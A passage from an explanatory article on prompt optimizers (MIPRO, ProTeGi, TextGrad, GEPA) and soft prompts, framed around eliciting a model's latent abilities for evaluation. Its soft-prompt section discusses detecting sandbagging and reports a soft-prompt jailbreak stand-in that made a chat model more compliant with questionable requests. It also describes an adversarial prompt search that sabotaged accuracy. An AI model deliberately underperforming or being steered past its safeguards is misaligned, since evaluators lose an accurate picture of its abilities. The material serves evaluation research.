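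MIPRO uses a *multivariate* TPE, which estimates $l$ and $g$ for combinations of options, because rating each choice separately would miss interactions, such as an instruction that works well only with certain demonstrations. But the options for any two of the four choices can be paired in 100 ways, and 20 trials can cover at most 20 of those pairings, so they provide little evidence about interactions.

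The scores are also noisy because, to save money, MIPROv2 runs each trial on a random batch of 35 validation items by default. At an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about 8 points, so a trial can easily land in the good group by luck. Every five trials, DSPy takes the configuration with the best average so far and evaluates it on the full validation set. At the end, it returns the configuration that scored highest in those full evaluations. With 200 validation items, the search in the example would take 1,050 pipeline runs for the batches and about 1,200 for the full evaluations. Trying all 10,000 configurations on 35 items each would take 350,000 runs.

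Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest keeping the number of options per choice below $T/v$, where $T$ is the number of trials and $v$ the number of choices. With 30 trials and four choices, the limit is 7.5, so ten options are slightly too many. For their HotPotQA pipeline, they used 30 options per choice and about 300 trials.

### Which part carries the gain?

The MIPRO experiments compared tuning instructions alone, demonstrations alone, and both. The target was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions. These are average test scores over five runs, with MIPRO's instruction-only version in the third column and BFRS in the fourth:

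| Task | Before tuning | Instructions | Demonstrations | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
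| Heart disease (yes or no) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations alone beat instructions alone on every task except HotPotQA with format rules. In that task, the answer had to be in lowercase if it was a person, end with "Peace!" if it was a date, and follow other rules for other categories. An instruction can state all of this, which a few examples can't show clearly. However, the seed prompt already contained the rules, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that their optimizers had limited ability to infer such rules without being given them.

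The largest gains are weaker evidence of latent ability than they seem. A demonstration for Iris pairs a flower's measurements with its species, so it gives the model data as well as showing it how to reason. On heart disease, a yes-or-no task, the untuned pipeline scored 26.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests many of its answers were in an unusable format. If so, part of the 52-point gain came from fixing the format.

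Adding instructions to demonstrations raised scores by 0.6 points on HotPotQA and 1.8 on HoVer. MIPRO did worse than BFRS on two tasks. The Iris results are also erratic, perhaps because the test set has only 75 flowers. Instruction tuning reached 56.7% when it started from a prompt that misspelled the data's "versicolor" as "versicolour", but 36.4% when it started from the correctly spelled prompt.

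In separate tests of the method's parts, giving the proposer summaries of the data and program raised an OPRO-style search's score from 25.7% to 32.5% on HoVer and from 36.0% to 39.0% on HotPotQA, but lowered it from 76.1% to 73.5% on ScoNe. Replacing random search over demonstrations with Bayesian search added 2.0 points on ScoNe and 0.4 on each of HotPotQA and HoVer, though the 0.4-point gains were not statistically significant. ReElicit's Gaussian process also added little. In both cases, the quality of the candidates seems to have mattered more than a sophisticated way of choosing among them.

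The line between an instruction and a demonstration is not always clear. In one ScoNe run, the best instruction told the model about a detective, a suspect wearing gloves and a weapon without fingerprints, and asked whether the suspect had committed the crime. This is far too specific to describe the task in general. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that such an instruction may work as a demonstration, or that the search may have failed to eliminate it.

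With newer models, the advantage of demonstrations is less clear. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, found that BFRS and MIPROv2 averaged within half a point of each other and barely beat a plain step-by-step prompt. DSPy's developers, in *Optimizers*, their guide to choosing a method, advise leaning towards instructions when the evaluation set is small or skewed. They reason that demonstrations learned from 50 training items describe those 50 items, while an instruction tends to capture something more general. They offer this as a default and give no measurements.

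### Where bootstrapping breaks

Bootstrapping needs some successes. If a pipeline solves 2% of its tasks, one pass over 100 training items yields two usable traces on average and has a 13% chance of yielding none. The successes will also tend to come from easier items, so the demonstrations may not help with the hard ones. An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability that the model rarely shows would face this situation.

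Like repeated attempts, repeated bootstrapping can help. Khattab and colleagues tested it on a HotPotQA agent that ran on Llama 2 13B and chose when to search. The agent scored 20.0% on development questions before tuning, 24.7% after one round and 40.0% after a second, compared with 28.3% with human-written demonstrations.

Another remedy is to take demonstrations from a stronger teacher model. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used GPT-4o for ScoNe and HoVer because the tasks were hard for Llama 3 8B. This is sensible for building a product, but it makes latent ability harder to measure. The target model may be copying a method it would never have produced by itself, and the evaluator would have to decide whether a realistic user could also supply such examples.

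The metric decides which traces become demonstrations, so traces it wrongly accepts end up in the prompt. If another language model grades the traces and its verdicts vary between runs, the optimizer keeps whichever ones happened to pass. DSPy's developers recommend a metric that always gives the same output the same verdict. If that isn't possible, they suggest using BFRS with a held-out validation set to average out some of the noise.

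A bad trace can pass even a perfectly consistent metric, because the metric usually scores only the final answer. Suppose a model can work out 40 of 100 yes-or-no problems and guesses on the other 60. About 70 traces will pass, and about 30 of those (43%) will have reached the right answer by luck. In a search pipeline, the model may make a useless query and still answer correctly from memorized training data, and the query then becomes a demonstration of how to search.

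A stricter metric can catch some of these cases. One example from Khattab and colleagues accepts an answer only if it also appears in one of the retrieved passages. This would reject an answer recalled from memory when the search found nothing relevant, but it would not catch bad reasoning about the right passages. Scoring the demonstration sets on validation items can also help, since useless queries should lower the score. However, if the model can answer the validation questions from memory too, a set full of useless queries may score as highly as a good one.

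## How do optimizers use written explanations of failure?

When a HotPotQA pipeline gives a wrong answer, its trace often shows which step went wrong, but MIPROv2 uses only the failed run's score. Several other optimizers give the trace to a language model, which writes an explanation of the failure and then revises the prompt.

### What an explanation adds to a score

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much such feedback can save in an idealized case. A solution has $L$ steps with $k$ options each, and only one option per step is right, as in a combination lock with $L$ dials. The learner tries a full solution, gets feedback and tries again. Their measure of difficulty, which ignores constant factors, depends heavily on the feedback:

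| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $k^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $kL$ | 50 |
| The right option for that step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

A learner told only whether its answer is right or wrong may have to try every combination of steps. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the learner can fix the steps one at a time.

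The result assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback isn't systematically misleading. The second assumption doesn't always hold for prompt optimizers. A checker can reliably detect that an answer has no unit, but a language model has to guess why the prompt led to that mistake.

### Criticizing a prompt from its errors

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, which first gives a language model the current prompt and a few items the prompt got wrong, and asks for reasons the prompt could have failed on them. It then gives the model the same prompt and items with one of those reasons, and asks for an improved prompt.

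One of ProTeGi's tasks was to decide whether a politician's statement was a lie, answering "Yes" for a lie. After the target model missed one, the criticism was that the prompt left out the speaker's possible biases or agenda. The rewritten prompt mentioned biases, but it also defined the answers as "true (Yes) or false (No)", which reversed the labels. ProTeGi has to test its rewrites because even a sensible criticism can produce a much worse prompt.

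ProTeGi uses a *beam search*, which carries the best few prompts (four, in the experiments) from each step to the next. At each step, it runs every surviving prompt on 64 training items and sorts the errors into groups of four. It requests four criticisms per group, makes one edit for each criticism, and paraphrases each edit twice. It then tests eight randomly chosen new prompts for each surviving prompt.

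To save rollouts, ProTeGi doesn't test all of these equally. In the version that did best overall, it repeatedly picks the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

and runs it on a few more items. Here $Q(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of items it has run on, $t$ counts the rounds, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term is large for prompts with few runs, so the testing goes to prompts that look good or that the search has barely tried. With GPT-3.5 as the target, this raised the score for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 0.77 to 0.85, compared with spreading the same budget evenly. The score is F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

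Across four yes-or-no classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on prompts that engineers had written in one quick pass by an average of 15.3%, and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. The test scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest among the four prompts in the final beam. In 12 repeat runs with a small budget, ProTeGi was one to five points more accurate than the APE-style search. Test scores peaked after about three steps.

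### Passing criticism back through a pipeline

ProTeGi tunes a single prompt, so it doesn't have to work out which of several model calls caused a failure. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, designed a method that can handle chains of calls. Suppose a pipeline writes a search query, retrieves passages and answers from them, and the answer is wrong. TextGrad works backwards from the end:

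1. An evaluator comments on the answer, for example that it names the director when the question asked for the author.
2. A language model reads the passages, the answer and that comment, and explains what was wrong with the passages: none of them mentions the author.
3. The model reads the query, the passages and the second comment, and explains what was wrong with the query.
4. The model reads the query-writing prompt, the query and the third comment, and explains how the prompt should change.
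5. A last call rewrites the prompt.

In general, if the outputs $w$ depend directly on a piece of text $v$, then

$$\text{feedback}(v)=\bigcup_{w}\ \mathrm{LLM}\big(v,\ w,\ \text{feedback}(w)\big),$$

which means that TextGrad collects one comment on $v$ from each place where the pipeline used it. This takes at most one extra model call per link in the pipeline.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to tune prompts for GPT-3.5, with the stronger GPT-4o writing the comments and revisions. It used 36 training examples, three at a time, and accepted a rewrite only if the validation score rose. Accuracy at counting objects in a list rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy's random search over demonstrations. The two methods tied at 81.1% on GSM8K, up from 72.9%, and at 79.8% on sorting words, up from 76.7%. Each task used a single model call, so these results don't test whether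 passing comments back through a longer chain of calls works.

TextGrad can also revise an answer instead of a prompt. In its best-known result, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA from 51% to 55% by revising each answer three times and taking a majority vote. This is test-time scaling, with no search for a better prompt.

### What "gradient" means here

Pryzant and colleagues call their written criticisms "gradients", and TextGrad's name refers to the same idea. A real gradient, like those AutoPrompt computes, is a set of rates of change. If the gradient of the error isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction will lower the error.

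TextGrad takes its order of operations from gradient descent. It runs the system, evaluates the output, traces the fault backwards, and updates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the term "gradient" as a metaphor. A written criticism contains no rates of change, and following it may raise the error. TextGrad also joins the comments from several items into one longer text, where gradient descent would add up their gradients.

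Prompt edits also have no natural step size. ProTeGi doesn't limit how much of the prompt the model rewrites. SkillOpt, a method examined in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), limits the number of additions, deletions and replacements per step and calls the limit a "textual learning rate". But adding the word "not" can change a model's behavior more than ten other edits.

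In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested whether these methods nevertheless behave like gradient descent. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they gave the optimizer wrong answers in place of the right ones. Real gradient descent would learn from the false labels and get worse, but they found no significant drop in test accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic with invented operations. They also ran the optimizer for 100 steps on only 30 training questions, long enough for gradient descent to start memorizing them, but training accuracy was about the same as after ten steps.

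Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the optimizer mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish, and seldom learns much from any particular question. Asking for a better prompt without a separate criticism step worked about as well in most comparisons. The evidence is weaker for setups that check each rewrite on validation items, because the researchers ran only five trials of each and could have missed sizable differences.

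One of the best optimized prompts worked because of a critic's mistake. The logic puzzles ask which characters are telling the truth, and the answer is occasionally "unknown". A language model acting as critic wrote, incorrectly, that one puzzle had a definite answer for every character. The optimizer turned this into an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That reason is false, but the instruction raised the score because the target model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

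### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written feedback with an evolutionary search. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works on a whole pipeline but rewrites one module's prompt at a time:

```
pool = [the pipeline with its seed prompts]
score the seed on every validation item
while rollouts remain:
    parent = a candidate drawn from the Pareto set
    module = the next module in turn
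    run parent on 3 training items, saving traces and comments
    ask the proposer to rewrite that module's prompt
    child = parent with the new prompt in that module
    run child on the same 3 items
    if child scores higher than parent on them:
        score child on every validation item
        add child to the pool
return the candidate with the best average validation score
```

The developer writes a *feedback function* that returns these comments along with the score. For HotPotQA, it lists the relevant documents the pipeline hasn't found yet. For IFBench, it lists which formatting rules the answer followed and which it broke. For code, it can return the compiler's error message. The proposer reads the comments together with the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, a step that Agrawal and colleagues call *reflection*.

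In the HotPotQA pipeline, the seed prompt for the second search was one line naming the input and output fields. GEPA's version was about a page long. It instructed the model not to paraphrase the question and to look for connected topics that the first search had missed. If the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region, for example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

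Such details are deliberate, because GEPA prompts the proposer to include "niche and domain specific factual information" in the instruction. This helps a product developer, but it means an evaluator's score may measure the model together with facts taken from the training set.

The three-item test is a weak filter. If the parent solves 60% of items and each run is independent, a child that solves 65% will beat it on three items about 39% of the time, and a child that also solves 60% will do so about 34% of the time. GEPA therefore rejects many good rewrites and accepts many useless ones, and it relies on the full validation set to identify the useless ones.

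Most of the rollout budget goes to full validation. With 300 validation items, a rejected child uses six rollouts (three for the parent and three for the child), and an accepted one uses 306. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) therefore postpones full validation until the pool is complete, so any child that passes the small test can become a parent immediately. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) draws several parents at each step and can request several rewrites of each.

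### Why GEPA keeps specialists

An optimizer that always rewrites its best candidate can get stuck making small changes to one idea. GEPA instead chooses its parents, the candidates it rewrites, from a *Pareto set*. For each validation item, it finds the highest-scoring candidates. It then drops any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning the other scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one.

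Here is an invented example with five candidates and six validation items, where 1 means a correct answer:

| Candidate | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% | dropped |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | dropped |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 25% |
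| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 25% |

All five candidates have the top score on at least one item. But A solves everything that the seed and B solve, and more, so GEPA excludes both when choosing parents. It draws from the other three in proportion to the number of items on which each has the top score: four for A, two for C and two for D. The exclusion affects only the choice of parents, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) notes, so the seed and B stay in the pool.

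A beam search of width two would keep A and B, which have the highest averages, and drop C and D, the only candidates that solve items 5 and 6. If C solves item 5 because its prompt mentions unit conversions, the search would lose that advice. GEPA can keep improving C or combine its advice with A's.

The Pareto set can also keep candidates that were only lucky. Suppose each of 20 candidates has a 5% chance of solving a certain hard item. The chance that at least one solves it is 64%, and that candidate may then stay in the set as a "specialist" despite having no special skill.

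In an optional step called *merge*, GEPA combines two candidates without calling the proposer. The candidates must share an ancestor, each score at least as well as that ancestor on average, and have changed different modules. If A improved the answering prompt and C improved the query-writing prompt, the child takes both improvements. If both candidates also changed the same module, the child takes that module's prompt from the higher-scoring candidate.

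To test the Pareto set, Agrawal and colleagues replaced it with simpler rules and ran each version on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average gain over the seed was 12.4 points with the Pareto set, 6.1 when GEPA always rewrote its best candidate, and 5.1 with a beam of four.

Merging was less reliable. It raised the average gain over six tasks from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 mini, but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 with Qwen3 8B. Most of that drop came from IFBench, where the score fell from 38.6% to 28.2%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merging came too early in the Qwen3 runs, before the candidates had developed different strengths.

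GEPA keeps the pipeline's structure fixed and returns a single candidate. *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) lets the search add a module or split one in two. *Adaptive-GEPA* (2026) keeps specialist prompts in the final program and routes each request among them, so the program can use their different strengths after the search ends.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

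Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO samples a group of answers to each training item and makes the better ones in the group more likely. It used 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA got roughly the same number as MIPROv2, between about 1,800 and 7,100. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Training / validation / test items | Seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
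|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 150 / 300 / 300 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 150 / 300 / 300 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 45 / 45 / 30 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
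| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

The paper's summary says that GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The 6% is the difference in percentage points between their average scores, and GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. There is no way to tell during a run that the best prompt has been found, so the run continued to 3,593 rollouts, about a seventh as many as GRPO used. GRPO also made the model slightly worse on IFBench, and GEPA's gain of 1.7 points is smaller than the standard error of almost 3 points for a test of that size. HotPotQA gives better evidence, with GEPA scoring 19 points higher than GRPO using less than a third of the rollouts.

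The summary also says that GEPA beat MIPROv2 by over 10%, but that figure reflects the largest leads on single tasks. The average lead was 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 mini. The summary's example is a 12-point lead on AIME 2025, which was with Qwen3 8B. The researchers tuned on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested on all 30 from 2025, running each five times. Repeated runs reduce the noise in the model's answers but don't add new problems, and 12 points is fewer than four problems out of 30. On the same task, MIPROv2 also lowered Qwen3 8B's score below its seed score, and GRPO beat GEPA by 6 points. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA led MIPROv2 by 8 points on AIME.

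The test sets were sound in that the search used none of their items. IFBench was especially demanding because its test items contain kinds of formatting rules that don't appear in the training data. Later studies on other tasks have been less favorable to GEPA, and some found no gain.

Some of GEPA's advantage over MIPROv2 probably comes from the feedback function's comments, which MIPROv2 doesn't use. TextGrad is a closer comparison because it had a similar budget and received the same comments, except for those addressed to individual modules. With GPT-4.1 mini, TextGrad gained 6.1 points on average, while GEPA gained 12.2.

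GEPA's prompts contained instructions but no demonstrations, yet they outperformed MIPROv2's prompts, which contained both. This reverses the pattern that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had found with Llama 3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change mainly to newer models being better at following long instructions and analyzing their own mistakes.

In one experiment, GEPA also ran in reverse, searching for a prompt that lowered the score without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The prompt it found added trivia to an ordinary instruction, such as the fact that honey never spoils. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses with the literal placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer.

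### Does the proposer need to read the failures?

GEPA changes several things at once, so its results don't show how much the written evidence contributes. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, kept a GEPA-like search fixed and varied what the proposer saw. Qwen3.5 9B was both target and proposer. At each of 20 steps, the proposer wrote five new prompts. In most versions, the search then screened each one on three training items and sent the best to full validation if it beat its parent. The last column below leaves out LiveBench-Math, where the gains were unusually large:

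| What the proposer saw | Average test gain, five tasks | Average without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| A random sample of runs | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| No runs, with screening | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No runs, without screening | 1.4 | 0.0 |

On LiveBench-Math, a proposer that read only failed runs raised the score from 34.0% to 67.7%. A proposer given only the task description and the current prompt reached 46.3% when the search screened its drafts. On the other tasks, reading failures gave no clear advantage over this second proposer with screening. Zhou and Cheng ran one search per version and task, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

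Melcer and colleagues found something similar on their logic puzzles. Generating five rewrites per step, and keeping the best only if it improved on the current prompt, worked better than accepting every rewrite untested. Testing a single rewrite per step this way brought no significant improvement. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having more chances to find a good prompt.

Zhou and Cheng also tested GEPA's practice of writing facts into the prompt. Telling the proposer to include domain knowledge gave test scores 0.9 points higher on average than forbidding it. Scores were 6.2 points higher on HotPotQA but 2.2 points lower on olympiad mathematics.

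## What do soft prompts reveal about latent ability?

The optimizers described so far all produce prompts made of ordinary tokens. A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its *embedding*, but the rest of the network accepts any vector of the same length. A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of such vectors, chosen by gradient descent. Because these vectors don't have to correspond to any text, a soft prompt may draw out abilities that no wording would. However, the training can also put information into the prompt that the model never had.

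### Training a prompt made of numbers

Let $P$ be a soft prompt of $k$ vectors, each as wide as the model's embeddings. The model receives these vectors followed by the embeddings of the input $x$, and should produce the answer $y$. Training minimizes

$$L(P)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{j}\log p_\theta\big(y_j\mid P,\,x,\,y_{<j}\big),$$

which is low when the model gives each token of the right answers in the training data $D$ a high probability. Gradient descent changes only $P$. The model's weights $\theta$, including its table of embeddings, stay fixed. Llama 3.1 8B has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 trainable numbers, about 0.001% of the model's size. The vectors can start as random numbers or, as *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes, as the embeddings of a text prompt.

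*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compared soft prompts with training all the weights of Google's T5 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did much worse on small models but matched full training on the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. The largest model also did well with a soft prompt of a single vector, while most of the smaller ones needed more. The scores come from the same development sets that the researchers used to decide when to stop training.

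Li and Liang, in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), insert trained vectors at every layer of the network. In their experiments, training only the input vectors worked much worse. Scores rose with prefix length up to about 200 vectors for summarization and 10 for describing tables in words, then fell slightly. Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, and every soft prompt can be written as a prefix, so prefixes are the most flexible of the three. That flexibility is a drawback for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do in response to inputs, because a prefix also sets the network's internal states directly.

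### Counting the vectors a behavior needs

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes measuring how accessible an ability is by the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to elicit it. If one vector is enough to produce a behavior, the behavior is easily accessible. If it takes hundreds, the behavior is "distant", and if no number is enough, the model may not support it.

Let $L(M,D,n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ with a trained prompt of $n$ vectors. The *conditional distance* is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold $T$:

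$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{n : L(M,D,n)\le T\}.$$

Many tasks have no obvious threshold. For these, Nordby uses *conditional saturation*, the length at which one more vector brings no meaningful improvement:

$$S(M,D)=\min\{n : L(M,D,n)-L(M,D,n+1)\le\epsilon\}.$$

(The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which any improvement at all would satisfy.)

The experiments used three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion. This table shows some of the losses on data not used to train the prompts. A loss of $L$ means the model gave the right token a typical probability of $e^{-L}$, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50%.

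| Task and model | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prediction, Pythia 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeating a one-token string, Pythia 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a nine-token string, Pythia 410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skipping ahead eight tokens, Pythia 410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
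| Finding a path on a grid, Pythia 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting chess moves, Pythia 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary prediction, TinyLlama before chat training | 2.3097 | 2.3423 | 2.2916 | 2.2863 | 2.2848 |
| Ordinary prediction, TinyLlama after chat training | 2.3342 | 2.3535 | 2.3071 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |

The first row is a null result that Nordby expected. Pythia's training had already optimized it to predict this kind of text, so there should have been nothing left to elicit. A soft prompt that greatly improved a model's predictions on its own training data could be a sign of *sandbagging*, or performing below its ability. Here the prompts made the predictions slightly worse. Nordby suggests that the prompts' training was noisy or stopped too early. If so, the null result is weaker evidence that nothing was hidden.

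Repetition was easy to elicit, and easier in larger models. With one vector, the loss on the one-token string was 1.81 for the smallest Pythia and 0.158 for the largest. The model could only have got the nine-token string, "the great and terrible meowster jones", from the soft prompt, so the vectors had to encode the string as well as trigger the repetition. Part of the "distance" is therefore just the length of the string.

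In the skipping task, the model has to predict a token further along in the text instead of the next one. The largest Pythia's loss levels off quickly, but at 7.10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,200 for the right token. Guessing evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Nordby suspects that the prompt may only have pushed the model towards common tokens. A task can therefore reach saturation even when the model does it badly.

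Chess needed by far the longest prompts. The 160M model's loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.910, but the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the model probably has no significant chess ability, only many small mechanisms that a long prompt can use.

The prompt may also have learned some chess, since it was trained on 28 million tokens of game records. For chess and pathfinding, Nordby generated each vector with its own small neural network. The chess networks took the players' ratings as input. With 1,024 vectors, the output layers of these networks have about 100 million trainable weights in total, nearly as many as the model itself has.

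The TinyLlama experiment is the closest to a safety evaluation. Chat training had made the model slightly worse at ordinary text prediction, and Nordby tried to undo this with soft prompts, as a stand-in for jailbreaking. With 64 vectors, the gap between the two versions shrank from 0.025 to 0.009. The prompted chat model kept some chat habits but was much more willing to go along with questionable requests.

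Nordby mostly tried soft prompts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors, so the results give only a wide range for the length at which performance saturates. Most runs also stopped before training converged, which is probably why 16 vectors did better than 64 in pathfinding on the two larger models.

### Does a trained prompt elicit an ability or teach one?

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, encountered this problem on the fact benchmark that Jiang and colleagues and AutoPrompt had used. Their method, OptiPrompt, trained a soft prompt for each type of fact and raised BERT's accuracy from 42.2% with AutoPrompt's tokens to 48.6%. They then asked whether BERT really knew the additional 6.4% of facts.

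The training facts didn't overlap with the test facts, but they still gave away some of the answers. A simple word-counting classifier with no language model behind it scored 24.6% on the test. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. Zhong and colleagues therefore split the test. They called a fact easy if this classifier, or a BERT with random weights or random embeddings, could predict it after training on the other facts. The rest were hard:

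| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Easy facts make up less than a third of the test, but they account for roughly four-fifths of AutoPrompt's gain over hand-written prompts and nearly two-thirds of OptiPrompt's. OptiPrompt's remaining gain, almost 9 points on hard facts, is better evidence that BERT stored more knowledge than earlier prompts had shown. It isn't proof, because a better classifier might be able to predict some of the hard facts too. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, also considers it unclear how much knowledge optimized prompts add themselves.

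A model's score with a soft prompt is a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model only if the prompt doesn't supply the answers. Testing on held-out items doesn't rule this out, because training can encode patterns in the prompt that also apply to new items.

In principle, a soft prompt can supply all the information needed for a task. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) designed a transformer in which a single vector determines the output for every input token. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the answer to input token $i$ should be token $m(i)$, the vector is $(m(1)/V,\dots,m(V)/V)$. This vector lists every answer, and the model only looks up the right one.

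The weights don't even have to be specially designed. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right soft prompt. Each prompt vector represents one known data point, $x_i$ with value $y_i$, and the network approximates

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

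a weighted average in which nearby points count most and $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The prompt holds all the data, and the network only does the averaging. This can take very long prompts. For functions on a ten-dimensional space, even in the smoothest case the theorem covers, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many vectors.

### What a prompt can change inside a transformer

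Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts are much less powerful in real models, because of how attention works. In an attention layer, each position $i$ in the text gives a share $A_{ij}$ of its attention to each position $j$. The shares add up to 1, and the layer's output $t_i$ is the average of the vectors at those positions, weighted by the shares, after multiplication by a fixed matrix $W_V$. Adding a prefix vector $s$ that receives a share $a_i$ gives

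$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij},\qquad t'_i=a_i\,W_V s+(1-a_i)\,t_i.$$

Suppose a position divides its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three words. If the prefix takes half the attention, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same ratio as before. In that layer, the prefix can only scale down the original output and shift it in a fixed direction. Training the weights can also change which words get the most attention. The result applies to text prompts too.

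They tested the idea on small transformers whose abilities they knew. One could sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on the new task, while prefix-tuning for that task gave 0%. Another model was trained on an equal mix of four tasks, with no indication of which one was wanted, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a single prefix vector per layer raised its accuracy on any chosen task to at least 90%.

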